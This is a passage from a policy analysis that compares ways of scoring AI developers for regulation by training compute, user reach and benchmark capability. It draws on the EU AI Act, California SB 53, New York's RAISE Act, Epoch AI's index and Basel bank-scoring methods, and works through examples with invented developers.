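To save money, the researchers would run the tests in stages. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would drop out first. The second stage has cut-offs of 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models would take the other tests and get a weighted score. The researchers describe these percentages as illustrative, and they don't make clear whether a model drops out of the second stage by missing one cut-off or only by missing both. This ambiguity affects Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus,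 which each miss one in the researchers' data, but both also fall below GPT-4o's weighted score.

The stages are conjunctive rules in front of an average, and they can overrule it, as an invented model shows:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Weighted score | Plain average | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 93.9% | 1.78 | 71.0% | In |
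| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | 63.8% | In |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | 63.5% | Out, by the average |
| Invented model | 60% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 3.48 | 86.3% | Out, at the first stage |

The invented model would have a higher weighted score than any of the 33 real ones, but an earlier stage eliminates it before it is scored. Such a lopsided model may be unlikely. The nine real models that score at least as high as GPT-4o all pass every stage, so for the real models the stages save testing costs without changing the outcome.

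They do make it easier to avoid classification. A developer that wanted to stay out would only have to hold its MMLU-Pro score to 64 percent, without lowering its other results. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers would take a poor result as a sign of a poor model. If the regulator got much better results using the same procedure, its figures would replace the developer's.

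The weights matter little in this example, as they do for most banks. A plain average of the four results puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Dropping one test at a time changed the order of only about 4 percent of model pairs, and dropping two changed between 6 and 10 percent. The researchers therefore also offer a simpler version, in which each test counts for 25 percent or the regulator sets the weights.

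This stability does not make the scores correct. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it repeatedly reached its output limit before giving an answer, an error that no choice of weights would have corrected. The researchers acknowledge the problem and call their data a proof of concept.

Principal components analysis suits this purpose better than it suits bank scores. The score uses the first component, which accounts for 69 percent of the variation in the results and represents what the four tests have in common. That is close to what the Act means by general capability, whereas what banks' figures have in common is mostly size, which does not necessarily measure harm. But if a model had one exceptional and dangerous skill, such as designing pathogens, that skill would add little to its score unless the basket included a suitable test.

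Hobbhahn and colleagues propose reviewing the tests and the threshold every six months. They would retire a test once the three most capable models were within one percentage point of its maximum score. In 2025 they already thought HumanEval might be too easy to separate the leading models. Each replacement also changes the weights, so a developer would have to rerun the tests to compare its model's scores from different years.

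### Capability indices outside the law

Organisations that rank models for the public have to make the same choices. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released in January 2026, averaged scores for agentic tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability, with a weight of 25 percent each. Like the Basel Committee, the firm weighted its categories equally, so the weight of any single test depended on how the firm grouped the tests.

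The research institute Epoch AI sets no weights directly in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together:

**expected result on a test = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))**

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker from stronger models. If D and a are both 1, a model with a capability of 1 is expected to score 50 percent, one with 2 is expected to score 73 percent, and one with 5 is expected to score 98 percent. Epoch fits C, D and a to all the available results at once. This puts models that took different tests on one scale, as long as enough models have taken several of the tests to link them.

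A test in this kind of index gives little information about models far above or below its difficulty, so its influence varies by model. The builder still affects the result by choosing the tests. If most were about mathematics, the index would largely measure mathematical ability. Neither Epoch's index nor Artificial Analysis's includes compute or the number of users.

### Counting users

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They would ask every company that offers access to a model, above a certain number of users, to report three figures each month:

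- registered users of a website or app who sent the model more than a minimum number of requests
- internet addresses that did the same without registering
- users who sent more than the minimum through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other software use the model

The regulator would add up the figures for each model across all the companies that offer it, then compare the total with a threshold. The researchers do not set the threshold or the minimum number of requests, because nobody knows how many people in the EU use each model. They suggest that reach might count as a relevant factor only when a model has millions of users. That is far above the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII, although the two figures measure different things.

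The total is an unweighted sum of users, so someone who asks a chatbot for a few recipes counts as much as someone who relies on it at work all day. Software companies that build products on a model count once as API users, and their customers count again as users of those products. Some people will also use the same model through several companies. Röttger and colleagues expect the double counting to be negligible.

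They leave out people who only read or see a model's output, because including them would count almost every internet user. They also leave out where a model is used, for example in hospitals, power grids or financial systems. This second omission is serious for a measure of the impact of failure. If a model with a few thousand users helped run a payment network, its failure might do more harm than the loss of a popular chatbot, but a user count would not reflect this.

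Röttger and colleagues are concerned with a different kind of harm, which does not require a model to fail. A model with a political or cultural bias can shift the views of a whole society if enough people use it, even if it is far less capable than the best models. They think this harm is almost certainly happening now but is less severe than the catastrophes highly capable models might cause. If they are right, a rule that required both high reach and high capability would not cover it. An "or" rule would cover it, and so could a sum, but its designer would have to decide how much mild, nearly certain harm equals a small chance of catastrophe.

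They present reach as one of several criteria but do not say how much it should count. Neither they nor Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a joint score, and Erben and colleagues make recommendations only about compute.

### The "and" rules in California and New York

American state laws classify developers instead of models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, has two tiers, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

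Every frontier developer must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and submit summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models to the state. The heavier duties are therefore conjunctive, meaning they apply only when a developer passes every threshold.

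New York adopted the same two tiers in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Large developers must register by then. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and its law starts to apply in 2027.

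Four invented developers show how the "or" and "and" rules differ. Each has one model and offers it in the EU:

| Developer | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Registered business users in the EU | EU AI Act | California, and New York from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | 50,000 | Systemic risk presumed | Large frontier developer |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | $300 million | 2,000 | Systemic risk presumed | Frontier developer |
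| C | 5 × 10^25 | $100 billion | 200,000 | Systemic risk presumed | Not covered |
| D | 8 × 10^24 | $1 billion | 60,000 | Only if the Commission designates the model | Not covered |

Developer C has 50 times the revenue of A and four times as many business users, but neither state's law covers it because its training run was too small. In a weighted sum, C's revenue could have offset its small training run. Developer B trained as large a model as A but avoids the heavier duties because its revenue is too low. Developer D passes the EU's figure of 10,000 business users, which creates a presumption about its reach and leaves the rest of the assessment to the Commission.

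Revenue is a poor measure of reach. A developer that gives its model away may have many users but little revenue, and a large retailer may earn billions while its models have hardly any users. SB 53 uses revenue to identify "well-resourced" developers, which has more to do with their ability to comply with the rules than with the harm they could do. Both states' definitions use compute as a proxy for capability, but neither includes a test of capability or a measure of reach such as the number of users.

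Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. In a weighted score, that increase might move many developers by a few points each, but under a conjunctive rule it removes every developer with revenue between the two figures from the upper tier and leaves the others unaffected.

New York's rule changed more. RAISE originally covered models that passed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. These two conditions measure almost the same thing. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 costs exactly $100 million, and the second condition adds nothing. If prices halve, a developer needs 2 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million, so the cost condition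 alone determines which models are covered. The amended law identifies large developers by the same revenue test as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Since revenue is less closely tied to compute than cost is, the second condition can now distinguish between developers that the compute condition treats alike.

New York's choice supports the view in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California's decisions affect AI rules elsewhere. California may yet change its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.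 These requirements favour a few fixed thresholds. Under a score based on shares of a total, as in the Basel method, a developer could not know its score until the others had reported their figures.

### Proposals to rank developers

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further towards regulating companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They proposed that the law should apply to developers based on company features such as yearly spending on AI research and development, regardless of the properties of any one model. They argued that thresholds for models go out of date quickly and that much of the risk depends on what a company does as a whole. Bank supervisors likewise designate banks, not individual loans or trades. But a spending threshold only determines which developers the law covers. It cannot rank them, and spending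 does not directly measure reach or capability.

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, came closer to proposing a composite score in 2024, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. If governments use compute at all, Hooker recommends that they adjust the threshold as the field changes and combine compute with other indicators of risk. The proposal concerns the risk of individual models and does not rank developers.

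Some organisations grade developers on safety. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, compares companies on risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, among other things. A good grade suggests that a company is less likely to cause an accident, which in banking terms is closer to the probability of failure than to its impact. A small, careless developer could therefore get a worse grade than a large, careful one whose failure would do far more harm.

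No published law, index or proposal appears to combine compute, reach and capability in one score for AI developers. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act comes closest, because it lists all three, but it has no weights and applies to one model at a time. To compare two developers with it, the Commission would first have to decide how to add up each one's models.

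## What happens when compute, reach and capability go into one developer score?

To see how such a score would behave, suppose that four invented developers, A, B, C and D, make up the whole market. Each has a share of total training compute and of total reach, as a bank does for each indicator in the Basel score. Each also has a value on a capability index, shown in the last column as a share of the index total of 280.

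| Developer | Share of training compute | Share of reach | Capability index | Capability as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 60% | 80 | 28.6% |
| B | 35% | 5% | 90 | 32.1% |
| C | 15% | 30% | 50 | 17.9% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 60 | 21.4% |

A is large in every respect. B has the most capable model but few users, and C runs a popular service on the weakest model. D is small, though its model is better than C's. The combining rules used for banks give these results:

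| Rule | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the three shares | 42.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.1 |
| Geometric mean | 40.9 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 10.2 |
| Maximum | 60.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 21.4 |
| At least 30% of compute and 20% of reach | In | Out | Out | Out |
| At least 30% of compute or 20% of reach | In | In | In | Out |

A ranks first and D last under every rule, but the order of B and C changes. The average puts B ahead. The geometric mean puts C ahead because it compares ratios. C has six times B's reach, while B has 2.3 times the compute and 1.8 times the capability of C, which multiply to 4.2.

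How B and C rank on the average also depends on the weights. If reach has weight r and the other two categories split the rest equally, B scores 33.6 − 28.6r and C scores 16.4 + 13.6r. B ranks higher when r is below about 41 percent, and C ranks higher when r is above it. Equal weighting sets r at 33 percent, which puts B ahead, but it would be hard to justify 33 percent over 42 percent, which would put C ahead.

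### Reach decides most of the ranking

Compute, reach and capability each have a nominal weight of one third, but their effective weights differ. Reach accounts for about 59 percent of the variation in the average scores, compute for 33 percent and capability for 9 percent. Reach shares range from 5 to 60 percent, while capability shares range only from 18 to 32 percent.

Real data would probably show a similar pattern. Röttger and colleagues expect the number of users per model to follow a power law, in which a few models have many millions of users and many others have few.

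Standardisation would equalise the spreads, and B would then lead C by much more (0.39 against −0.61). But with so few developers, the weights would probably shift even more from year to year than they would for banks. The score could instead use the logarithm of reach, so that each tenfold increase in users adds the same number of points. The Technology Achievement Index uses logarithms for telephones and electricity because, as the OECD explains, they matter most at the early stages of technological advance. The harm done by a widely used AI model probably does not level off in the same way.

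The dominance of reach may be justified. If harm is proportional to the number of people affected, A's twelvefold lead over B in reach should count for a lot. But reach should not dominate if B's lead in capability is more dangerous than its effect on the score suggests, and the index cannot be used to determine whether it is.

### An index without a natural zero

A developer can have no users or use no compute, but no index defines zero capability. Epoch AI calls absolute values on its Capabilities Index "meaningless by themselves". It set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, but it could have chosen other numbers. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. The OECD handbook calls this an interval scale and gives temperature as an example. A temperature of 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, since the same temperatures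 in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

Converting an index like this into shares treats its zero as real. Adding or subtracting a constant leaves every difference between the developers the same, but it can reorder them:

| Capability index of A, B, C and D | Average: B | Average: C | Geometric mean: B | Geometric mean: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80, 90, 50, 60 | **24.0** | 21.0 | 17.8 | **20.0** |
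| 40, 50, 10, 20 | **27.2** | 17.8 | **19.4** | 15.5 |
| 230, 240, 200, 210 | 22.4 | **22.6** | 16.8 | **21.7** |

The third row shows that even the plain average, which seemed to favour B, favours C if the index starts from a higher number.

If the score is a sum, a regulator can avoid the problem by adding capability in index points instead of shares, but it must then decide how many percentage points an index point is worth. C leads B by 5 percentage points on compute and reach combined, and B leads C by 40 index points on capability. B therefore ranks higher if an index point is worth more than one eighth of a percentage point, wherever the index starts. This method doesn't work for a geometric mean, which needs a true zero.

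Another option is a measure of capability that has a true zero, such as the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR. This is roughly the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half its attempts. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If the invented index behaved in the same way, B's horizon would be 256 times as long as C's, and B would have 79 percent of the four developers' total. Capability would then be the most influential category instead of the least, and B would almost catch A in the average (39.6 against 39.9), although the models would be the same. Neither measure shows whether danger grows with the index or with the time horizon, because neither measures harm.

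### Compute and capability may count one thing twice

Developers buy compute in order to get capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind Epoch AI's index, models the link as:

**capability = k × log(training compute) + b**

Here k measures how much capability rises as compute multiplies, and b measures how good the training recipe is. The researchers estimated k from families of models that shared a recipe. If all developers used the same recipe, b would be the same for everyone and compute would fully determine capability. A score that weighted compute, reach and capability equally would then give compute two thirds of the weight, one third directly and one third through capability.

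Training recipes differ, and they improve quickly. According to Epoch AI's web summary of the paper, better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so software accounts for slightly more than half of the progress over time. A capability index therefore adds information to a compute figure, though the two overlap a good deal.

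In the example, the correlation between compute and capability is 0.87, almost the same as between size and interconnectedness for banks. Counting compute and capability as two categories gives reach one third of the weight and puts B ahead of C. If they are instead one category with half the weight, and reach has the other half, C is ahead by 23.2 to 19.3. The OECD handbook advises, for voting methods, that no dimension should have more than half of the total weight. Three equal weights break that rule if compute and capability are one dimension, because together they get two thirds.

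Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, weakens the link between compute and capability. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compares two models on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86 percent, while Qwen3-235B, which took nearly 60,000 times as much training compute, scored 85.7 percent. The compute gap is so large that the smaller model's figure must leave out most of the compute used to train its base model and its teacher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. But it helps weaker developers catch up, which may be how a company like D gets a better model than C with less compute.

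A developer can estimate compute before training, so a regulator could use it as a stand-in for capability until test results arrive. That does not justify adding compute and capability together once the results are available.

### A developer has many models

The Basel score treats a banking group as one balance sheet, but a developer's models are harder to combine. A regulator can add up the models' compute, and can add up their users if it counts people who use more than one model only once. It can't meaningfully add up capability, because two models that each score 80 on a capability index are not equivalent to one that scores 160. The obvious choice is to use the score of the developer's most capable model.

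Suppose A has two models whose figures combine to those in the first table:

| | Compute | Reach | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's advanced model | 32% | 5% | 80 |
| A's cheap model | 8% | 55% | 40 |
| A as a developer | 40% | 60% | 80 |

The conjunctive rule, which requires 30 percent of compute and 20 percent of reach, covers A as a developer but neither of its models. Multiplying reach by capability would have a similar problem even if the index had a true zero. The product for A as a whole is 60 × 80 = 4,800, while the products for its two models add up to 2,600. Using the larger number treats A's best model as if it were also its most widely used, which it is not.

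But A could move the users of its cheap model to its advanced model tomorrow, in a single update. The figure for the whole developer therefore reflects what A could do, while the figures for its models reflect what it does now. Erben and colleagues add that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one, which is another reason to score the developer.

Scoring the developer also makes reach easier to measure. Röttger and colleagues reject user surveys for single models, because people often don't know which model they are using, but think surveys could give reasonable estimates for products or model families. A regulator could use them to check a developer's user numbers without relying only on company reports. Röttger and colleagues also reject public proxies such as downloads, search volume and social media mentions, which measure popularity and are easy to manipulate.

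Other companies can run models with public weights, so a developer's reach includes people who have never dealt with it. Those people could carry on as before if the developer went bankrupt, so they would hardly count towards the harm from its collapse, though they would count fully towards the harm from a biased model.

### Harm from capability alone

The right combining rule depends on how the harm comes about. For serious misuse of a capable model, the number of users may hardly matter. Suppose each percentage point of reach stands for a million users, and one user in a million wants to carry out a devastating attack. A then has about 60 such users and B about five. The chance of having at least one is 99.3 percent for B and practically 100 percent for A. If one successful attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk therefore depends mainly on whether the model can help such a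 user succeed.

American officials have acted on a theory like this. Lawfare reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model, and that officials later lifted them. The model was new, so its established use cannot have been the main concern. According to Claims Journal (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's measures excessive for the safety issues involved. The episode is much better evidence of what officials feared than of how much harm the model could have done.

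A general capability index is also an imperfect guide to this kind of danger. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still help with a cyberattack. Vanschoren would add direct tests for harmful behaviour, though many are still under development.

### Harm from reach alone

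Besides the bias in popular chatbots that worries Röttger and colleagues, shared faults can do harm through reach alone. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on AI in American banking, models how far two banks' AI-driven decisions move together:

**correlation = baseline + δ × (bank 1 uses AI) × (bank 2 uses AI) × (overlap in suppliers)**

Each of the two terms for using AI is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the overlap runs from 0 to 1, and δ is the extra correlation from sharing a supplier. A fault in a shared model can hit many banks at once, even if they have no dealings with each other. The formula has no term for the model's capability.

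It also implies that harm may grow faster than reach. A supplier used by 60 percent of banks links about 36 percent of all pairs of banks, while one used by 30 percent links about 9 percent. Doubling reach quadruples the links, so a score proportional to reach would understate the difference between A and C.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that a shared model becomes a more valuable target for attackers as more firms depend on it. Each new customer therefore makes the others a little less safe without being charged for it. The paper proposes caps on concentration and a charge modelled on the G-SIB surcharge. It observes that the criteria for designating critical technology suppliers to the financial sector cover reliance and substitutability but not capability. The argument about attackers would not fit a Basel-style score, because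 it concerns the likelihood of an attack and the Basel Committee keeps the probability of failure out of its score.

### Harm that needs both, and harm that needs either

Some harms require both a capable model and many users. Companies are likely to hand important work to AI agents only if the agents are good at it, and the damage from a shared fault then depends on how much work each company has handed over and how many companies have done so. The total harm from fraud may similarly depend on the number of fraudsters and how much the model helps each one. Multiplying reach by capability fits these cases because the harm disappears if either is zero. The evidence is mostly theoretical so far.

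*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act also requires two conditions together: a model must have high-impact capabilities and pose a systemic risk. Otherwise, the Act would cover a highly advanced model with nearly perfect safeguards.

Each theory ranks the four developers differently:

| How the harm comes about | Matching rule | Order |
| --- | --- | --- |
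| A few people misuse a capable model | Capability alone | B, A, D, C |
| A widely used model has a bias or fault | Reach alone | A, C, then B and D level |
| Many firms rely on capable agents with a common fault | Reach × capability | A, C, B, D |
| Either misuse or a widespread fault is enough | Maximum of the two shares | A, B, C, D |

The maximum suits a regulator who wants to catch the worst harm a developer could cause by any one route. B's 32.1 for capability is only slightly higher than C's 30 for reach, and their order depends on the arbitrary zero of the index. The regulator can avoid this comparison by setting separate thresholds and counting a developer that passes either one. A sum is also defensible for harms that can happen independently, if the regulator wants the expected total and can measure both harms on a common scale.

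In these theories, compute matters only as a sign of capability. It might count in its own right if the worry is concentration. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses the risk of capacity gathering in a few AI companies that become too big to fail or too influential. It cites the G-SIB rules and suggests obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance. A company's share of the world's compute would be a fair measure of this concentration, whatever its models can do.

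### What banks have and AI developers lack

Economists could try to fit the bank weights to outside data, even if the results were poor. Doing the same for AI developers would be much harder.

Most of the world's largest banks have listed shares with a long price history, while several leading AI developers have listed only recently or not at all. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing that month but had not decided on the timing. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares had traded on eleven days, whereas the ECB study used three years of daily returns to estimate each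 bank's ΔCoVaR. Google's AI business belongs to Alphabet, whose share price also reflects search, advertising and cloud services.

A longer history would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic's shares opened 34 percent above the offer price and lost more than half of that gain by the afternoon, while investors disagreed about how profitable the company would become. A share price reflects expected profit, so it would reflect harm to the public only if that harm also cost investors money.

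Regulators have few bank failures to study, such as Lehman Brothers and the regional banks of 2023, and no leading AI developer has collapsed in a way that would show how much its customers depended on it. There are also few AI developers to compare. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the number of American companies building frontier systems at five to ten, while the ECB study got unstable weights even with 73 banks.

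Banks also report the same thirteen figures on the same date, using common definitions, while AI developers have no common reporting form. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute, from the hardware used or from the model's parameters, and call for standard methods. They note that among the makers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated its compute. Public data on user numbers are just as scarce.

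Lawmakers would have to build much of this from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI and concludes that it describes its limits on other laws in far more detail than its measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. A new supervisor could collect the data. According to Lawfare, the White House was reviewing a plan in July 2026 for one modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers.

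### Incident records

Without market data, a regulator might set the weights so that the score best predicts the harm AI has already done. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) offers a way to classify the incidents in existing databases. Records of real harm are more appealing than share prices because they concern the public, not just investors.

Weights fitted to incident records are likely to be biased towards reach, however. Suppose that every million users produce one recorded incident a year, so that A has 60, C has 30, and B and D have five each. Weights fitted to these records would give everything to reach and nothing to capability. Now suppose that only B's model is capable enough to create a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster as bad as 10,000 ordinary incidents. B's expected harm is then equal to 105 ordinary incidents a year, more than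 A's 60. But there is a 90 percent chance that ten years of records would contain no such disaster, in which case the weights would still look well founded.

Incident counts also depend on safeguards and reporting. A careful developer has fewer incidents than a careless one with the same models and users, so the records mix the chance of an accident with the harm it could do. A developer that attracts journalists will have more of its incidents recorded. Records may therefore be more useful for comparing ordinary harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, than for weighing those harms against a catastrophe.

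Interruptions offer narrower evidence. When Anthropic had to disable Fable 5, its customers lost a major model overnight. Researchers could assess how hard the model was to replace by measuring how much work stopped and how fast customers moved to other models. But a short interruption is milder than the permanent loss of a developer, and it provides no evidence about misuse.

### Asking experts

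Experts can consider events that have not happened yet. With only three categories, the methods in the OECD handbook are easy to apply. The analytic hierarchy process, for example, needs only three comparisons. Asking experts to compare whole cases may work better, because even one answer limits the weights. An expert who thinks C is more dangerous than B, and who accepts the average as the combining rule, must give reach a weight above 41 percent. If the same expert thinks B is more dangerous than a version of C with 20 percent of reach, the weight must be below 53 percent. A few more pairs would narrow the range.

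The answers would still depend on which harm each expert has in mind. An expert worried about pathogens would pick B over C at almost any level of reach, and one worried about political bias would pick C. Averaging their answers produces a weight that neither of them thinks is right. Röttger and colleagues note that experts disagree about how probable and how severe the dangers of frontier capabilities are. Adding more experts would not remove the disagreement, though a survey could show how wide it is.

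Who is asked matters for the same reason. The OECD wants experts who understand the whole subject and not just one indicator. For the top level of a sustainability index, where economic, social and environmental goals compete, it thinks ordinary voters should be asked. Weighing a biased chatbot against a small chance of catastrophe is partly the same kind of choice between competing goals.

The paper on agentic AI and financial stability recommends a more disciplined method, reverse stress testing. Supervisors start from a systemic failure and work backwards to the attack that would cause it, because the dangerous cases are not in the historical record. This could show whether a given failure requires a capable model, many users or both, which would help supervisors choose the combining rule. It would not give the probability of the failure, which is also needed to set the weights.

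### One score or a profile

The alternative to a composite score is a profile, a published table that lists each developer's compute, reach and capability separately. People who build indices have long disagreed about whether to combine indicators, and the OECD describes two camps. Aggregators think a single figure can capture something real and that it gets the attention of the media and policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop once they have a good set of indicators, mainly because they find the weighting arbitrary.

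The case for one score is strongest if a duty has to grow with importance. A charge like the G-SIB surcharge needs a single number, and so would the obligations that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests scaling with a company's size. A published formula also makes the trade-offs visible. A regulator with only a profile still has to decide whether to inspect B or C first, and may use weights that nobody else can see or challenge.

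A score can also catch developers that stay just below every threshold. Suppose a developer has 29 percent of compute, 19 percent of reach and a capability share of 28 percent. A rule with thresholds of 30 percent of compute or 20 percent of reach does not cover it, even though its average of 25.3 is higher than that of B, which is covered.

The best argument for a profile is that different harms call for different duties. B needs strong protection against model theft and thorough tests for dangerous capabilities. C needs checks for bias and a plan for keeping its service running. Röttger and colleagues argue more generally that risks from reach and risks from capability take different methods to find and reduce. Scores of 24.0 for B and 21.0 for C would probably put both in the same bucket, with the same duties, and hide why each is there. Bank supervisors can accept this because their main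 tool is extra capital, which absorbs losses whatever their source, but AI regulators have no equivalent tool.

Capability may need a profile rather than a single score. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in its index. If each counted equally and capability made up a third of a developer's total score, one benchmark would carry 0.8 percent of the total, so the score would hardly change if a model suddenly became good at designing pathogens. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions whether a single scale makes sense even for general ability, since some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. It fits four separate abilities instead.

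A profile's thresholds are as arbitrary as weights, and journalists or investors can still add up its columns into a single score. A profile is also harder to interpret than a ranking. Regulators could publish both a profile and a score, as the Basel Committee does when it releases the thirteen figures behind each bank's score, but they would then need to decide which one has legal force.

For now, the profile seems the safer basis for AI developers' legal duties, because it does not require deciding how much reach a given amount of capability is worth. A regulator could put developers with a capability index of at least 85 under one set of duties and those with at least 20 percent of reach under another. B would fall under the first, and A and C under the second. The combining rules disagree on whether B or C ranks higher, but that would matter only if the regulator wanted to charge them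 different amounts.
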